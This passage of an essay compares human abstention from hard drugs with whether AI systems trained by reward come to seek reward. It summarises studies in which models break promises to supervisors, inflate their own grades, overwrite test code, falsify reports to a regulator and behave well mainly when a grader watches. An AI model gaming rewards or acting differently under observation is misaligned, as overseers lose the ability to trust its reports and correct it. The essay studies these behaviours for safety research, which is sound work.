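If nobody's behaviour changed, the researchers could look at the adults who had said beforehand that they feared arrest but felt no disgust, had no moral objection and were curious about cannabis. If the cost explanation is right, these adults should be the first to buy it. If they received and believed the account but still didn't buy any, either some other cost was deterring them or they had misjudged their own reasons.

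## What follows for reasoning about trained AI systems

Set out step by step, Turner's argument from human restraint to AI systems seems to need six premises:

1. People learn what to want partly from reward.
2. Heroin and cocaine would give them an unusually large reward, and most adults roughly know this.
3. Most adults nevertheless refuse these drugs or never look for them.
4. They do so because they care about other things, and not only because penalties make the drugs a bad bargain.
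5. Learning from reward produced those other concerns.
6. Training an AI system by reward resembles human learning in the respects that matter for premises 4 and 5.

The conclusion is that an AI system trained by reward need not seek reward.

A single example would show that a mind trained by reward need not seek it. If one woman would turn down cocaine that was free, safe, legal and secret because of concerns she had learned from reward, that would be enough, even if everyone else abstained only because of external costs. But developers want to know whether their own system is likely to seek reward, and for that it matters how common such people are and how closely their upbringing resembles AI training.

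If the values explanation is right, premise 4 is true. The argument then depends on premises 5 and 6. Christiano doubted premise 5 because some of what parents feel for their children may come from evolution.

If the cost explanation is right, premise 4 is false and human restraint is no evidence for Turner's conclusion. It doesn't follow that people are reward-seekers, because the threat of dismissal would deter both someone who wants only pleasure, since pleasures cost money, and a mother who has to feed her daughter. The cost explanation should still worry a developer whose system could raise its own score without risk, because that system, like Maya at a party where she couldn't be penalized, would have no external cost to deter it.

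If people learned their aversion from the costs, premise 4 is true of most adults today but might not be true of people who grew up without those costs. In that case, the human example applies to an AI system only if something in its training instills an aversion, as the costs did in people.

### A substitute for watching addicts

One writer who compared wireheading with heroin noticed this problem. The writer thought that people refuse heroin because addiction wouldn't help them achieve their goals, and that an AI system might reason the same way under three conditions. The system must not get the chance to tamper with its reward during training, training must have some chance of giving it the goals its designers want, and it must realise that wireheading would make it prefer wireheading to those goals.

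The last condition seemed hardest to meet, because people have the benefit of seeing what hard drugs do to others. The writer therefore suggested training the system among other agents, where it could recognise that it was in the same situation as them.

This might work if the other agents visibly came to harm. But a wireheading agent may look healthy, and if developers keep and copy the agents with the highest scores, it will also look successful. An observer would then be as reassured as Leo was by his colleagues. It would also work only if the observer already cared about what the wireheader has lost. A robot that sees another robot pressing its button beside a pile of rubbish has no reason to be put off unless it wants the rubbish in the bin. So watching others might protect goals that training has already produced, but it can't give an agent its first goals.

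### How little restraint under penalties shows

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether the penalties are still in place. Suppose we think the values and cost explanations are equally likely, and then see someone refuse a drug that carries heavy penalties. If the values explanation is right, the chance of this was 90%, and if the cost explanation is right, it was 80%. The odds in favour of values become

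$$\frac{P(\text{values} \mid \text{refusal})}{P(\text{costs} \mid \text{refusal})} = \frac{0.9}{0.8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1.125$$

This is a probability of 53%, so we have learned almost nothing from the refusal. Ten independent refusals would raise the probability only to 76%, and refusals by people who face the same police and prices are not independent.

Suppose we start again from even odds and see someone refuse the drug when she knows it carries no penalty. This refusal has a 70% chance under the values explanation and a 10% chance under the cost explanation. The odds are now 7 to 1 in favor of the values explanation, or 88%. This one refusal is stronger evidence than sixteen of the other kind, but it still doesn't distinguish a value from a learned aversion.

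An AI system that behaves well while its developers can catch and correct it is like the person who refuses drugs under heavy penalties. Its good behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would do if cheating carried no risk.

### Good behaviour in front of a grader

During training, developers usually score a system's output with an automated grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Maya's hospital would have the same difficulty telling its nurses' motives apart if it observed them only on days when it tested them for drugs.

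Secret tests don't fully solve this, because recent language models can often detect tests. This awareness can arise without a hidden plan. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on reward-seeking, argues that models learn about graders and safety tests from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Later training then strengthens reasoning about what a test measures, because that reasoning happens to earn high scores.

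Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a restricted tool, which they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

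The documents had to describe two parties who disagreed. When earlier versions described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it, much as some young Swedes took the ban on cannabis as evidence that the drug was dangerous. A model might then follow the grader's preference because it had inferred that users shared it.

The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved copies, from partway through a training run that built up the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training.

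| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty, like Ben's fear of fentanyl, was conditional, and it depended heavily on what the checkpoint believed the grader would reward. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty made little difference while the grader rewarded finishing, since the checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any of these documents.

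These figures come from unfinished models, not from one that OpenAI released. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which probably lowered the number of broken promises in both versions. The method doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. But in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues report the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

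Removing the grader may not show whether a model avoids cheating because of its values or because of the penalty, since it can also remove the reward for cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in environments where they knew it could cheat. The model went on to do serious harm in simulations where that could earn a high score, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. Testing such a model without a grader is like watching whether Maya takes cocaine at a party where nobody has any. A better test would keep the reward for cheating and remove only the penalty, like offering Maya cocaine that is free and safe.

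### When a system can set its own reward

Free and harmless cocaine exists only in thought experiments, but researchers can let an AI system decide its own score. Africa and Ting (2026) did this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* The models did arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive and summarised news stories, under three conditions.

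| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check |
| Honest | Yes | An outside check, which ignores the model's grade |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

A short proof predicts what should happen in the last condition. Suppose full marks are worth 1 and honest work earns at most $r$, which is less than 1. Whatever the system does now, it can give itself full marks in every later round, so cheating now is better by at least

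$$Q(\text{cheat}) - Q(\text{work}) \geq 1 - r > 0$$

The models inflated their grades. On a scale from 0 to 1, their grades for summaries exceeded the true quality by about 0.55 even when the grades didn't count, and by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, so control over the reward added about 0.37. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer whether an answer is right. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

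However, these models are closer to Turner's baby with cocaine in the crib than to Maya. They had no established goal that cheating threatened, and during 500 rounds of training they received more reward for higher grades. Turner would expect this training to strengthen the habit of giving high grades, whether or not the models wanted reward. The experiment shows that a reward a system can set for itself teaches the wrong behaviour, but not what a system with other goals would do when it first got the chance to set its own reward.

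Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, went further by varying the penalty for tampering. Simulated agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three "needs" that built up over time, and they earned extra reward by relieving these needs through exploring, picking up objects and opening doors. Some agents could reset all three needs with one action. Across several settings, 71 of 80 agents without this shortcut learned the task, compared with only 2 of 80 agents with it. In one setting, Metoyer then penalized the agents for each use of the shortcut. Completing the task was worth at most 1 point.

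| Price of using the shortcut once | Agents that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

The agents whose shortcut carried no penalty weren't maximizing their reward, although the result resembles the cost explanation in that a modest penalty kept agents at their task. Relief could earn an agent at most 0.75 points, the total of the needs it started with. In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the shortcut once or twice and then finishing the task. The agents with no penalty earned about 0.7, and their choices stayed close to random. So the shortcut seems to have stopped them from learning without making them effective at seeking reward.

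Metoyer used separate groups of agents at each price, so the comparison can't show whether an agent that learned under a price of 0.1 would still avoid the shortcut once the price was removed. We would need to know that to tell a learned aversion from a response to the price.

### What models learn from text

A language model can also learn about cheating from what it reads. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this changes what a model does. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend. The researchers generated two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In one, Claude always tries to do what users intend and never reward-hacks. In the other, it is driven to maximise reward and often cheats. Neither set contained a demonstration of cheating.

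After reading one set or the other, models did tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing phone review that could easily become misleading. The table shows how often the two most capable models cheated.

| Model | Before reading | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

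The effects were modest, and in each of two smaller models, one of the two sets did not have the expected effect. Hu and colleagues followed the reading with more realistic training, which removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviours, such as overwriting the code that tests a program. Some milder effects remained.

A further experiment showed that training on documents can change a model in ways that don't show in its ordinary behaviour. Some models were trained on the documents in which Claude cheats and then trained as helpful assistants, after which they showed very little reward-seeking. But when the researchers put them in a toy environment that encouraged cheating, they showed much more reward-seeking than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

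Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't erase them.

As described, both experiments changed what models read about how AI systems behave, but neither separately varied what they read about the harmful consequences of cheating. In the hypothetical New York family, this is closer to the younger brother learning to despise "crackheads" than to his sister seeing their uncle lose everything. The results suggest that a second-hand description can change behaviour, but neither experiment tested whether reading about such consequences creates an aversion to cheating. The results also point to a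 risk in letting a system observe wireheaders, because a model that reads about an AI system cheating and suffering for it could learn that AI systems cheat instead of learning that cheating leads to suffering.

### When cheating is allowed

Other experiments change whether cheating breaks a rule. This is a rough counterpart of stigma, since the same act can be disgraceful in one setting and normal in another. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on programs that passed a few given tests without solving the problem. During training, some of the models were also told to care only about passing those tests. These models later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same programs without the instruction. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

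*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) extends this to reinforcement learning. Models that learned to reward-hack also became more misaligned in other tests. But models whose prompts presented hacking as acceptable scored about as well on those tests as models that had never learned to hack. Similarly, a boy who bluffs at poker may be less likely to learn that lying works than one who gets away with lying to his parents.

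However, the permission only worked when it came in the prompt. Researchers used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief didn't prevent the wider misalignment. Dev's sincere objection to cocaine had just as little effect on what he did. If beliefs learned from documents can have so little effect on behavior, a model might describe the costs of wireheading perfectly and still not avoid it.

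Even giving a model permission in the training prompt may only confine the problem to certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that models trained this way can look aligned in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training, much as many soldiers used heroin in Vietnam but not at home.

### The case for Turner and the case against

The permission experiments support Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A model could earn reward for the same cheating whether or not the prompt allowed it, but what else it learned depended on the prompt. If learning from reward simply produced a desire for reward, a sentence in the prompt shouldn't matter so much. The thoughts that led to the cheating may have been about following an instruction when the prompt allowed it, and about getting away with something when it didn't.

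Turner can also say that cheating is not the same as seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues agree, giving the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests. It may do this from habit, without representing the grader. Metoyer's agents also neglected their task without getting as much reward as they could have.

Everyday use provides some further support. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a contribution to a 2026 online debate, argues that a model that sought reward unconditionally would be far less useful than the ones people actually have, because it would waste huge amounts of time on tricks that worked in training but obviously couldn't work for a customer. Another participant disagreed, saying their own experience with the models was worse. Neither side's impressions can settle what the models would do for a large enough reward.

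Turner's critics can reply that models seem to follow reward more closely as training goes on. In the o3 run, sensitivity to the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, while responses to users, developers and an invented European law changed much less when the grader wasn't involved. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend in a simple setting, where a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested exploited flaws in its instructions at a non-negligible rate in most of eight settings, and linked this to reinforcement learning. Habit may not explain all of this, since the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat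 because it raises their score.

One critic used a simple game to show how a desire for reward could emerge. A network chooses between two levers. Only one gives a reward at any time, and which one does occasionally changes. A network with no memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change until further training corrects it. A network that receives its past rewards as input learns to switch after a few failures, even if training has stopped. The same kind of training produced both networks, but the first has a habit, while the second behaves as if it were trying to get reward. So Turner may be right about what a training method does directly but wrong about what the trained system ends up doing.

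Other critics think people do pursue reward, but badly. On this view, someone refuses a lifetime of artificial bliss because they can imagine their family's grief vividly but the future pleasures only vaguely. A system that added everything up more accurately would accept. If so, human restraint results partly from a limitation that a capable AI system might not share. This is speculation about how people decide, and Turner can answer that a better planner would also foresee more clearly how much it would lose of what it cares about.

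The evidence from AI systems counts against assuming that a heavily trained model won't seek reward just because most people don't take heroin. It doesn't refute Turner's modest claim, because even the o3 results differ greatly between checkpoints. The evidence also makes safety training harder to judge. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that alignment training may change what a heavily trained model believes about its graders without changing what it values.

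### Where AI systems differ from people

People can avoid cocaine partly because they choose whether to try it the first time. During reinforcement learning, an AI system makes huge numbers of attempts, so it may stumble on a way to cheat and receive the reward before it has any reason to refuse. Byrnes expects that designers could get a brain-like AI system hooked on a reward button. He compares this with getting a person addicted, and thinks the designers would first have to remove the system's other drives so that nothing competed with the button. (He calls it a terrible plan.)

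Addiction also tends to make people less capable, which limits the harm they can do and serves as a warning to others. A high score does not inherently make an AI system less capable. If the score also leads to more training or wider use, the system may become more capable as it gets more reward. There would then be no deterrent like the visible ruin that put teenagers in New York off crack, unless developers supplied one.

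A model's information about addiction comes from text. It can describe withdrawal, prison and a parent's shame without having risked any of them, and its training data may contain more accounts of these things than any person has witnessed. Maya's knowledge of cocaine is second-hand too, but she has a body and a job that the drug could damage, and she has watched patients die. Nobody yet knows whether training on text alone can substitute for those experiences.

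Researchers who study AI systems have an advantage over those who study people, because they can repeat a system's training with the penalties removed. They could train three identical copies of a model in environments where it could cheat. The first would lose points whenever it got caught. The second would face no penalty but would first read about systems that cheated and what they lost by it. The third would have neither the penalty nor the reading. The researchers would then convince all three that cheating carried no penalty, keep the reward for it, and see which of them cheated.

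| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three cheat | The penalty worked only while it lasted, and reading about costs had little effect |
| Only the first refuses | Facing the penalty produced an aversion that outlasted it |
| The second refuses and the third cheats | Reading about costs can do some of the work of experience |
| All three refuse | Something in their earlier training was already enough |

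The third copy is like a child who grows up without seeing the consequences of drug use, but researchers could train it in weeks instead of waiting a generation. They could also switch off learning during the test, which would let them make the same offer to an unchanged model a thousand times. By contrast, accepting one line of cocaine may change what Maya wants before anyone can offer her a second.
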